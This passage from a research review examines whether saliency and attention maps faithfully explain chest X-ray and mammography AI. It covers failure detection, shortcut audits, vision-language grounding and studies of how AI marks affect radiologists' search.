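XRAI was the best at marking disease, but its maps changed too little when everything the network had learned was erased, so it failed the test of dependence on the model. Anyone who judged the methods by how well their maps matched the radiologists' outlines would have chosen XRAI.

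Passing the randomisation test is only a minimum requirement. The test rules out maps that ignore the network's weights, but a map can change with the weights and still omit half of the evidence. Grad-CAM passed the test on both networks that Chapagai and colleagues trained. When they randomised only the final layer, the new maps' similarity to the originals fell to around zero.

Poor repeatability is harder to interpret, because two networks can reach the same answer from different evidence, and faithful maps should then differ. The pass mark of 0.5 was also just the midpoint of the similarity scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The result is still a practical problem for a hospital, because a routine software update could move the highlights on the same X-ray without changing the diagnosis.

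Arun and colleagues recommend using a detection or segmentation model to locate disease. This advice is useful for taking a second look at an image, but not for auditing a model.

### When the answer changes and the map does not

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, altered the X-rays and left the network unchanged. To test what they called sensitivity, they looked for subtle changes to the image that altered the model's prediction and checked whether the map changed too. To test what they called robustness, they looked for changes that altered the map and checked whether the prediction changed too. If only the map changed, a radiologist would see a different explanation for the same prediction.

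Both tests use the prediction-saliency correlation. *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI* (2023) describes it as the ordinary correlation between the sizes of the changes in the prediction and in the map. It runs from −1 to 1, and a dependable map would score close to 1. Across seven methods on chest X-rays, the highest score was 0.25 for sensitivity and 0.12 for robustness.

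The group also tested a research prototype from a commercial vendor without access to its internal workings. Altered images reduced its AUC by 8.6% without affecting the map. Two radiologists then examined 270 pairs of X-rays and correctly identified the altered images less than 44.8% of the time, so they could not have relied on spotting the alteration to detect a problem.

An algorithm searched for these alterations, so the scores are close to a worst case and may be better on ordinary scans. But the weakness also affects ordinary scans, where the contrary evidence that Grad-CAM omits can still reverse the model's answer.

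### Attention maps for pneumothorax

The most favourable results for newer methods come from Wollek and colleagues, who compared gradient-weighted attention maps with Grad-CAM on a vision transformer in 2023. They recorded the model's score while hiding patches of each X-ray in order of importance. To avoid blacking out parts of the lung, they filled each gap with a patch from an image the model had scored at zero.

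If a map is faithful to the model, hiding its most important patches first should make the model's score drop quickly. On one collection, the area under the score curve was 0.04 for the attention maps and 0.12 for Grad-CAM, where lower is better. Hiding the least important patches first should keep the score high for longer, so higher is better in that test, and the areas were 0.67 for the attention maps and 0.37 for Grad-CAM. The attention maps were also more repeatable, with a similarity of 0.57 compared with 0.12 for Grad-CAM.

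This is good evidence that the attention maps reflected the transformer better than Grad-CAM did. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, so the result may be weaker evidence of how attention maps compare with Grad-CAM on those networks. The attention maps still marked the disease poorly. On the collection with exact outlines, only about 16% of the area they highlighted lay inside the pneumothorax, compared with 11% for Grad-CAM.

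Three readers, a radiologist and two residents, then looked for pneumothorax on 160 X-rays. They answered once after seeing the X-ray with the model's prediction and again after seeing a map. Their combined sensitivity rose from 64% (211 of 330) to 65% (216 of 330), and specificity stayed at 84%. Grad-CAM maps brought no improvement, while attention maps raised detections from 83 to 86 out of 135.

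Three extra detections are too few to show whether the map helped or the gain came from chance or from looking twice. The readers rated 47% of the attention maps and 39% of the Grad-CAM maps as useful. The researchers also mixed in artificial maps made from the true outlines of the pneumothoraces. Readers found these useful in 63% of the cases where the model had correctly detected a pneumothorax, so they often found even a perfectly placed highlight unhelpful.

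### Maps and radiologists' gaze

A map might also gain trust by highlighting what radiologists look at. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods for chest x-rays* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) used eye-tracking records from five radiologists who had read the same 91 X-rays. The initial comparison was almost meaningless because everyone looks mostly at the lungs. A plain outline of the lung region correlated with the radiologists' gaze as closely (0.637) as another radiologist's gaze did (0.632).

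To correct for centre bias, the researchers subtracted each map's similarity to the average gaze pattern. The best Grad-CAM version then scored 0.029 and another radiologist scored 0.028, where a random map scores 0. On a second corrected measure, where random maps score 0.5, the radiologist scored 0.558 and Grad-CAM scored 0.529.

The two scores on the first measure are nearly tied, but both are close to zero. Once the common pattern is removed, radiologists hardly resemble one another, so their level of agreement is easy to match. The best-scoring version also averaged the maps for every possible label, including findings the model did not report. When the researchers used only the reported findings, which is closer to what a product would show, the score was −0.002. In any case, gaze records searching, and radiologists spend much of that search on healthy tissue.

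### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a question and answer in words. Some can also ground a finding, which means giving its coordinates or a box around it. Researchers test both this ability and the models' attention maps.

Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Diagnosis*, laid an 8 by 8 grid over X-rays from CheXlocalize, told each model which finding was present and asked it to pick the square that best located the finding. Averaged over nine findings, GPT-5 hit the target 49.7% of the time, GPT-4 39.1% and the medical model MedGemma 17.7%. The older Grad-CAM pipeline had reached 59.9% and the radiologists 80.1%, though with a slightly different definition of a hit. Only 6.3% of GPT-5's answers were anatomically implausible, such as a pneumothorax in the shoulder. Most of its misses were therefore in places where the disease could have been,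 which would make them harder for a hurried reader to dismiss.

Models did no better when asked to draw boxes. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 queries, mainly about organs. GPT-5.5 did best with a mean IoU of 0.24, while a fixed box in the centre of the image scored 0.10. For small targets such as nodules, the models drew boxes that covered a whole organ or a quarter of the image. Developers have since replaced several of the models in these two studies, so the scores may understate what current models can do.

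When Chen and colleagues added some correct boxes to the training data of a small open model, its IoU rose from 0.11 to at least 0.36. Training the same model only on answers improved its answers, but it could not produce any usable boxes. Answering and drawing boxes are evidently separate skills, so a box beside an answer does not necessarily show where the answer came from.

Attention maps from these models did even worse. In *XBench* (2025), the map's hottest point fell inside the marked region in 7% of cases for CLIP and 9% for BioMedCLIP, two models that learn by matching images with captions. For nodules, the figures were 2.5% and 0%. Models that link words to image regions more directly did better, and models that classified disease more accurately also tended to locate it more accurately.

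Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested faithfulness as well as location. They hid each of 256 patches in turn and recorded how much the answer shifted, to map what the model depended on. This map correlated negatively with the attention map for the three versions of MedGemma and for Qwen3-VL (−0.05 to −0.17), so attention was, if anything, slightly higher on patches that mattered less. One method that combined attention and gradients hit the marked disease in up to 51% of cases on CheXlocalize, but on a different set of X-rays its map also correlated negatively with how much each patch mattered.

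Attention does carry some information, however. *PSF-Med* (2026) reports that, on average across 200 cases, models attended 41% less to the correct region when rephrasing a question changed their answer. The paper calls the overlap between attention and boxes an imperfect measure of grounding.

### When location and evidence come apart

Poolpol and colleagues define a faithful map as one that identifies every region with a substantial influence on the model's output, and no others. This definition doesn't depend on where the disease is, so a map can match the lesion perfectly and still be unfaithful if the model's answer depends on something else.

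Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as the finding. In three models that do use the image, this changed only 17.5% to 33.5% of the correct answers. Hiding an equally large area in a far corner changed 3% to 10%, so the lesion did affect some answers. For the rest, the models may have used signs elsewhere on the X-ray, or guessed. A text-only model got 91.8% of these questions right, because it nearly always answered yes and every finding was present. A neat box around the lesion would have looked like a good explanation for any of these answers, whether or not the model had used the lesion.

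Making a map better at locating disease can make it less faithful to the model. Qiu multiplied a classifier's map by one from a second network, which was trained without disease labels and highlights whatever looks unusual for its position. The combined map overlapped better with radiologists' boxes than Grad-CAM did at the lenient pass mark. But when he hid parts of the image and measured how the classifier's score changed, the combined map was the least faithful of the three he compared. Part of it came from the second network, so it partly described information the classifier had not used.

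A map can also look wrong but accurately reflect the model. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), experts graded 116 heatmaps from a chest X-ray model and found 54.3% acceptable. They gave 26.7% the lowest grade, mostly because the highlight was on pacemaker leads or other hardware. The grades don't show whether the model relied on that hardware. If it did, these were the most valuable maps in the set because they exposed a shortcut; otherwise, they were simply wrong.

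Legitimate evidence can also lie outside the outlined area. Saporta and colleagues note that radiologists recognise a pneumothorax partly by the absence of normal lung markings near the chest wall. Arun and colleagues note that low lung volumes and signs of a portable X-ray machine suggest the patient is in hospital, which is associated with pneumonia, although no one would draw a box around either feature. GPT-5.5's accuracy on yes-or-no and one-word questions about anatomy fell from 84.8% to 66.8% when Chen and colleagues cropped the images to exactly the correct organ, probably because the model had been using the surroundings.

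Saporta and colleagues concluded that location scores alone could not distinguish a bad model from a bad mapping method. Hiding regions of the image can help, but Poolpol and colleagues warn that the size of the hidden patches and what fills them also matter.

*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) first finds X-rays where the region that drives the model's answer is known. It uses an editing model to realistically alter the region experts marked, and keeps an X-ray only if the edit changes the answer. On those X-rays, a map that highlights another area instead is wrong. The method needs both expert annotations and a model that can edit a single region, and so far chest X-rays are the only kind of medical image with both publicly available.

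## Whether a map can reveal that the AI is wrong

An attribution map that often marks the wrong place could still warn of errors if it looked different when the model was wrong. Yan and colleagues assume that it does when they advise distrusting heatmaps that extend outside a breast tumour.

Researchers use the term failure detection for predicting, without knowing the true diagnosis, whether a particular output is wrong. A failure detector gives each output a score, and a good one gives correct outputs higher scores than wrong ones. The detector's area under the curve, or failure AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score unrelated to errors would have a failure AUC of 0.5.

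In the earlier example of ten X-rays, the model made four positive calls. Three were right, with scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and one was wrong, with a score of 0.70. Two of the three correct calls scored higher than the wrong one, so the model's own score has a failure AUC of 2/3, or 0.67, on its positive calls.

The AI already produces that score with every answer. A map takes extra computing and some of the radiologist's time, so it needs to provide information about errors that the score doesn't.

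### A test in two countries

Chapagai and colleagues trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They tested both on 25,554 other X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. They counted each pairing of an X-ray with a finding as one decision, for a total of 303,768 decisions per model. Both models ranked the NIH X-rays fairly well, with average AUCs of 0.85 and 0.84. But most findings are rare, and between 47% and 66% of positive calls were wrong, depending on the model and the site.

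The researchers reduced each map to one number, anatomical enrichment, which measures how strongly the highlighting concentrates on the chest:

enrichment = share of the attribution inside the chest region ÷ share of the image that the region covers

If 80% of the attribution falls in a region that covers half the image, enrichment is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Attribution spread evenly over the image gives 1. Dividing by the region's size adjusts for differences in how hospitals frame the chest. Software drew the region around the lungs and heart, and on average at least 96% of the area radiologists had marked as disease lay inside it. When enrichment is low, much of the map's colour therefore falls on things that are unlikely to be disease, such as lettering in a corner.

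The comparison signal was the confidence margin, the distance between the model's raw score and the raw score at its threshold. The table gives each signal's failure AUC for positive calls, using Grad-CAM maps. For the last column, the team combined the margin with a measure of how much the model's output changed when they mirrored the X-ray, then recorded how much adding enrichment changed the failure AUC.

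| Model and site | Margin | Enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

The margin was a modest signal of error. Enrichment was close to chance except for the convolutional network in Hanoi. Adding enrichment to a detector calibrated at the NIH barely improved it, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 at any site. LIME and SHAP, which the team ran on smaller samples, did no better for the transformer.

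### A warning sign that reversed between hospitals

Adding enrichment did the most damage for the convolutional network in Hanoi, even though the result there looks like a partial success. At the NIH, among positive calls with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the combined detector learned to rate such calls as more likely to be errors. In Hanoi, concentrated maps more often accompanied correct calls, and adding enrichment therefore lowered the detector's failure AUC from 0.669 to 0.646. LIME and SHAP shifted in the same direction between the two sites, so the reversal was not specific to Grad-CAM.

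Chapagai and colleagues think much of the reversal came from the mix of findings. Within a single finding, enrichment typically predicted errors at close to chance level at both sites, with a median failure AUC of 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. Infiltration, a loose term for hazy areas in the lung, shows how a mix of findings can create a signal. The network reported infiltration on 195 Hanoi X-rays, but only 58 X-rays there showed it, so at least 137 of those calls were wrong. The maps for the infiltration calls were also spread out, with a median enrichment of 1.33, compared with 1.94 for an enlarged heart. So many wrong calls with spread-out maps make enrichment look like an error detector, even if it cannot separate a right infiltration call from a wrong one.

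Such a pattern does not help a radiologist looking at a single infiltration call. The team also refitted the detector with labelled cases from Hanoi. Enrichment then received a positive weight, but the gain was only 0.009, and its confidence interval included zero.

### Why a confident false call can have a sensible map

A classifier makes a confident false call when something in the image strongly resembles the finding. For instance, a blood vessel crossing a rib can look like a nodule, and it lies in the lung, where a real nodule would be. Since the map only redistributes the evidence behind the model's score, it highlights the lookalike. Fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's positive calls, right or wrong, had an enrichment below 1.

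For positive calls, enrichment was almost unrelated to the margin, with correlations of at most 0.15, so duplicating the margin does not explain why it failed. Enrichment measured something other than confidence, but what it measured had little to do with whether the call was correct.

In other false calls, disease is present but the model names the wrong one. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, audited three models on the Hanoi data using Integrated Gradients. When a model named the wrong finding, its map still concentrated on real abnormal regions more than expected by chance. A reviewer who checks only whether the colour falls on something abnormal would approve such a map. Even for correct answers, at most 15.3% of the attribution fell inside the radiologists' boxes. The group concluded that overlap between a map and a box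 should not count as evidence of a correct diagnosis.

### Missed findings

When the model makes no positive call, the possible error is a missed finding. The convolutional network's maps were more concentrated for findings it had missed than for findings that were truly absent, so enrichment was informative here, but in reverse. Its failure AUC was 0.351 at the NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. If a concentrated map is treated as the warning sign, these become 0.65, 0.70 and 0.78, all better than enrichment's results for positive calls.

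The likely explanation is a near miss, in which the network found evidence in one place but not enough to reach the threshold. A near miss also scores just below the threshold, so the margin already captures it, with failure AUCs of 0.70 to 0.84. Adding enrichment to the detector calibrated at the NIH raised its failure AUC by at most 0.002 for the convolutional network and 0.008 for the transformer.

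In exploratory analyses, refitting the detector with local labels helped with missed findings. The gain at Stanford was 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer, and the gain in Hanoi was 0.024 for the convolutional network. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that labelled local cases would be better used to reset the thresholds. With its NIH threshold, the convolutional network detected 42% of pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) cases at the NIH but less than 1% at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford X-rays well, with an AUC of 0.83.

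### What the three-site study leaves open

Enrichment is a crude summary of a map. A map centred on a chest tube can score as well as one centred on the collapsed lung, because both lie inside the chest region, and so can a map centred on the wrong lung. A radiologist can see these differences, but the study had no readers, so it cannot show whether radiologists would have caught errors that enrichment missed. The team also didn't test other summaries, such as how much Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP disagree about the same call.

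The labels limit the NIH results in particular. Software extracted those labels from radiology reports, so some positive calls counted as false were probably real findings that the labels omitted. Panels of radiologists labelled the Stanford and Hanoi X-rays, but the Stanford set had only 16 pneumothoraces and 10 lung lesions.

A more favourable result comes from outside radiology. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* (2026) reports that attention entropy, a measure of how widely a map spreads its highlighting, distinguished correct from incorrect classifications of blood cells. This is only a first step, because the model's confidence also distinguishes them. The paper also reports that Grad-CAM performed poorly on staining artefacts, overlapping cells and complex immature cells, where human oversight matters most. On chest X-rays, a 2026 study by Ademola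 and Bodhani combined explanation quality with confidence to decide when to hand a case to a person. Chapagai and colleagues describe the study's gains as marginal.

### Confidence as the error signal

Keeping only the more confident half of the positive calls, those with the largest margins, shows how useful the margin is in practice. In Hanoi, this reduced the share of the convolutional network's positive calls that were wrong from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it only to 50.3%. At the NIH, choosing by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every call (64.8% wrong, against 63.6%). Choosing by margin reduced the share of wrong calls at every site, by 6 to 14 percentage points.

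However, discarding the less confident half of the network's positive calls in Hanoi would have lost a third of the disease it had found. The network made 1,160 positive calls there, 504 of them correct, and the confident half contained about 336 of the correct ones. The margin is more useful for deciding which calls to check first than for deciding which to discard.

Researchers have tried for years to improve on the model's own confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt et al., 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical imaging datasets, and no advanced method consistently beat this probability, the simplest of the nine. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2023) found that it performed best overall in a larger comparison.

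One popular alternative is to alter the image slightly and see whether the answer changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested this on everyday and medical images with small rotations, blur, noise and other mild changes. On unaltered test data, the consistency of a model's answers detected errors less well than its plain confidence in every family of models. For one group of convolutional networks, the consistency check had an AUC 0.057 lower and took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

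Their explanation is that altering the image can flip an answer only if it closes the gap between the raw scores of the top two answers, and the software already computes that gap from the original image. Consistency could still add information if the scores moved further for wrong answers than for right ones. But among predictions with the same gap, the size of the movement predicted errors barely better than chance (AUC 0.515).

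In the same study, confidence failed to detect deliberately manipulated images. It was often higher for them than for clean images, so it separated the two with an AUC of 0.37, worse than chance, while consistency reached 0.83. The confidence a model states in words needs a separate check. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) cites audits in which vision-language models answered questions about brain MRI and stated an average confidence of 0.82 to 0.97 on their wrong answers. A model could still state higher confidence when it is right, but those averages leave little room for that.

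### How maps helped expose shortcuts

Auditing a model for shortcuts requires less of any single map. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, studied networks that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. In their data, 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% from the NIH. A network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking the New York and NIH X-rays by hospital alone would have given an AUC of 0.861.

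The group trained another network to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from those two sites. Class activation maps revealed one of its clues, a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Because the maps came from the network that identified hospitals, they showed that the X-rays contained this clue but didn't show whether the pneumonia network used it.

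Retraining the pneumonia network gave better evidence that it was exploiting which hospital an image came from. When pneumonia rates in the training data were equal at Mount Sinai and the NIH, the AUC was 0.739 at those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

The token was only part of the problem. The map's grid had 49 squares, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty. To make the token stand out, the group had subtracted the average over the image, which hid the evidence spread across the rest of it. A reviewer who saw only those heatmaps might have cropped out the token and considered the problem solved.

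Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency X-rays were in inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

Maps played a larger part in an audit of COVID-19 models. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models the same way as several published ones, taking X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from elsewhere. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the left and right markers, arrows and the edges of the image.

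The team then tested what the maps suggested by swapping the markers between a COVID-19 X-ray and a negative one. The models' predictions shifted with the markers, and by more than when the team swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, because patients' positions differed between the two sources.

Testing at a new hospital would not have exposed every flaw. DeGrave and colleagues found the same difference in positioning in their second set of hospitals, so a model could use it there and still appear to work. This is a strong reason to look inside a model as well as measure its accuracy at other hospitals.

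The choice of map affects what an audit can find. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024), Grad-CAM consistently highlighted clinically relevant areas such as the lower lungs. Finer maps that traced the gradient back to the pixels also highlighted monitor wires, tubes and written annotations. The paper calls these possible shortcuts because they were inferred from the maps.

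### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In those audits, the researchers already had reason to suspect a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked whether maps help people detect a shortcut they have no reason to suspect. They planted shortcuts in the training images, so they knew what each model had learned. In one test, models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, and they added a hospital tag to the X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty. They also planted a striped pattern and a blurred background. A model counted as relying on a shortcut if adding the shortcut to other images changed the model's answer to the class paired with it more than 85% of the time.

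The group compared maps by visual similarity, where two random images score close to 0 and identical images score 1. They tested four methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, which also traces the score back to the pixels. When the model relied on the tag and the tag was in the image, the maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map of the tag. An auditor who suspects the tag and chooses images that contain it can therefore see it in the maps.

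The same maps also produced false alarms. Even when a model ignored the tag, its maps of tagged images matched the ideal map with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. A tag that is bright on the map is not enough to show that the model uses it, which is why DeGrave and colleagues' swapping experiment was important.

An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it. The team compared maps of these images from models that relied on the tag with maps from models that didn't, and concluded that the maps did not reveal the problem. The evidence is less decisive than that, because the maps did differ for three of the four methods, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. But a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, and a hospital usually has no copy of the model without this flaw for comparison. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

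Two hundred people then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine learning model before. For classifiers that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the researchers had warned people about possible shortcuts. The maps made people less enthusiastic, but a median of 3, the middle of the scale, is not a rejection. The median fell to 2 only in the group that had received the warning and used a tool that tests a model's reliance on concepts the user names. Radiologists would know far more about chest X-rays than these participants knew about dog breeds, so they might do better.

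*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more hopefully that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task.

### Testing a suspicion without a map

Once someone suspects a shortcut, the simplest test that is more direct than a heatmap is to compare the model's accuracy on images with and without the suspected feature. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites an analysis by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues of a pneumothorax model trained on NIH X-rays, which had an AUC of 0.940 on images with chest drains and 0.770 on images without them. This comparison only requires a record of which patients had drains.

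Auditors can also edit the suspected feature and see whether the answer changes. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes such a test for the view, the direction in which the X-rays pass through the patient. The researchers trained classifiers to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on data in which the view was linked to the diagnosis. They set the strength of this link at ten levels, from none to very strong. They then changed the view with an image generator and compared the classifiers' answers on the original and edited images. As the link grew stronger, the AUC on edited images fell towards chance while the AUC on real images declined more gradually, so ordinary accuracy figures understated the problem.

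Unlike a heatmap, this test can expose a shortcut that affects the whole image. Training on edited images also made the classifiers rely less on the view without making them worse at detecting effusion, whereas it is unclear how to fix a shortcut after a heatmap exposes it (*RoentMod*, 2025). But an auditor still has to suspect the view before she can edit it, and the generator must leave everything else in the image unchanged.

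### Detecting a change of hospital from explanations

Explanations might also reveal that a model is being used on unfamiliar data. *Explanation Shift* (2023) trains a second classifier to distinguish explanations computed on new data from those on familiar data. If the second classifier does better than chance, the new data have changed how the model uses its inputs. This method does not require the patients' true diagnoses.

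Such an alarm can go off even when the model is as accurate as before. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example with a model that adds two numbers. In the original data, the first number lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. In the new data, the ranges are swapped. The model's predictions have the same distribution and are just as accurate, but the explanations now give more credit to the first number, and this change sets off the alarm.

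Chapagai and colleagues observed something similar on real X-rays. In Hanoi, the convolutional network's maps became less concentrated on the chest for four of ten findings and more concentrated for none, but its average AUC rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably helped by cleaner labels. The shift in the maps disappeared when the team pooled all findings, because the mix of findings had also changed. They also cite a 2026 study by Mamun and colleagues in which attribution inside the lungs stayed largely stable at new hospitals while the model's probabilities became less reliable. Monitoring attribution alone would probably have missed that decline.

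Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, demonstrated the problem with a controlled experiment on two chest X-ray classifiers. They monitored the networks' internal features instead of attribution maps. When they altered those features in ways that left every output unchanged, a monitor of the features raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. Across 30 changes to the images themselves, such as blur and lower contrast, the shift in the average output probability predicted the loss of accuracy in the models' probabilities better than any other signal. Neither classifier had met the study's own quality standard on these X-rays, so the results concern the monitors, not how either classifier would perform in a hospital.

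## How marks change where a radiologist looks

A highlighted region can change how a radiologist reads a scan even if it gives no reliable information about the AI. It draws her eyes to one place, perhaps at the expense of others, and may reassure her about the areas the software left unmarked. Nearly all the evidence concerns detection marks, not attribution maps, and most of it comes from mammography, the X-ray examination used to screen women for breast cancer.

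### Why a search ends

After her first overall impression, a radiologist examines the scan in a series of fixations, which are brief pauses with the eye held still. Together, these fixations cover little of the image. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a July 2025 study by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, tracked the eyes of 12 breast screening radiologists and counted any part of the breast within 2.5 degrees of a fixation as covered. Without AI, the radiologists covered an average of 11.1% of the breast.

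Nobody looks at everything during a search, so people must decide when to stop, and they seem to do so with a poor idea of where they have already looked. Drew and Williams (2017), in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, infer this from search errors, which account for about a third of the nodules missed in lung cancer screening.

The problem is worse when targets are rare. *The message matters*, a paper on computer-aided detection, describes many experiments in which people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, and the effect also appears among expert mammographers. Cancer is very rare in screening. *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) reports that the Dutch programme found cancer in 0.72% of the women it screened in 2024.

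Software that marks suspicious regions gives the radiologist a new reason to stop searching, because the absence of marks is evidence that a scan is normal. Suppose 100 of 10,000 women have breast cancer, which is close to the Dutch rate after adding the cancers that screening misses. The software marks 90 of the cancers and puts a false mark on half of the healthy women's mammograms. That leaves 4,960 unmarked mammograms, 10 of them with cancer. The chance of cancer on an unmarked mammogram is about 1 in 500, compared with 1 in 100 before the software ran.

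A radiologist who searches unmarked mammograms less carefully will rarely miss a cancer as a result, but only she can find the ten cancers that the tool did not mark.

### Mammography experiments from 2004

The classic experiment on this problem is *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004). It followed a British trial of the R2 ImageChecker software, in which the software's marks did not change readers' average performance. The trial included too few cancers that the software had missed to show how readers handled them, so the researchers put together a new set of 60 cases with many more of them.

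Thirty of the 60 women had cancer. The software marked the cancer in 10 of them, marked only the wrong places in 11, and marked nothing in 9. Twenty readers judged the cases with the software's output and 19 others judged them without it. The table gives the share of correct decisions, meaning a recall for further tests if the woman had cancer and no recall if she did not.

| Cases | With software | Without software |
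|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, falsely marked | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The gap was widest for cancers without marks. Experienced readers later examined the cancers knowing where they were, and the researchers concluded from their answers that six were probably invisible on the mammogram. Excluding those six changed the figures for unmarked cancers to 33% with the software and 54% without it, so the gap remained.

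However, the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Readers without the software also did better on cancers the software marked correctly and recalled more healthy women, which suggests that they may have been more willing to recall women. If that accounts for the 9-point gap on correctly marked cancers, the missing marks would explain about 16 points of the 25-point gap on unmarked ones.

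The readers also had a misleading impression of the software. They had all taken part in the earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases contained one or two unmarked cancers and 6 to 11 unmarked healthy women. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody told the readers this. Five of the ten readers who later filled in a questionnaire said the marks were more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones, although the software had missed two-thirds of the cancers.

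Alberdi and colleagues propose two explanations. Readers may have stopped searching early when they saw no marks, or they may have noticed the cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. The second explanation is more plausible than it would be if the marks had been on screen from the start, because readers had instructions to study the films before looking at the software's output. Without eye tracking, the experiment could not distinguish between the two.

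In *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?* (2012), Trafton Drew, Corbin Cunningham and Jeremy Wolfe tracked the eye movements of untrained volunteers as they searched for faint targets in noisy images. In both experiments, volunteers with marks examined less of the image than volunteers without them. In the experiment where marks showed possible target locations, the marks improved performance overall, but volunteers with marks missed unmarked targets more often than volunteers without marks.

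There is also evidence for the second explanation. In an experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, participants who found a cancer were more likely to call it benign when the software had marked the wrong place. The same laboratory has found this effect in some of its other experiments but not all.

### Eye tracking on cancers that the AI missed

The software in those experiments is long obsolete. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested a current commercial product from Lunit with ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The study comes from Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham, and *Radiology* published the full paper in July 2026.

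A camera tracked the readers' eyes as they judged 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, the same cases with the AI. The AI marked every region that it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI had got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and falsely marked regions in 14 of the 20 healthy women.

Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, a typical reader found ten unaided and five or six with the AI (median sensitivity of 71% and 39%). The same people read the same cases both times, which avoids the main weakness of the 2004 experiment.

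For healthy women whose mammograms the AI had falsely marked, specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. This is surprising, since one would expect false marks to cause false alarms. Readers may have taken a low score beside a mark as a sign that the spot was unlikely to be cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a healthy woman's mammogram on which the AI had placed three marks, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on it without AI, but only two did with AI.

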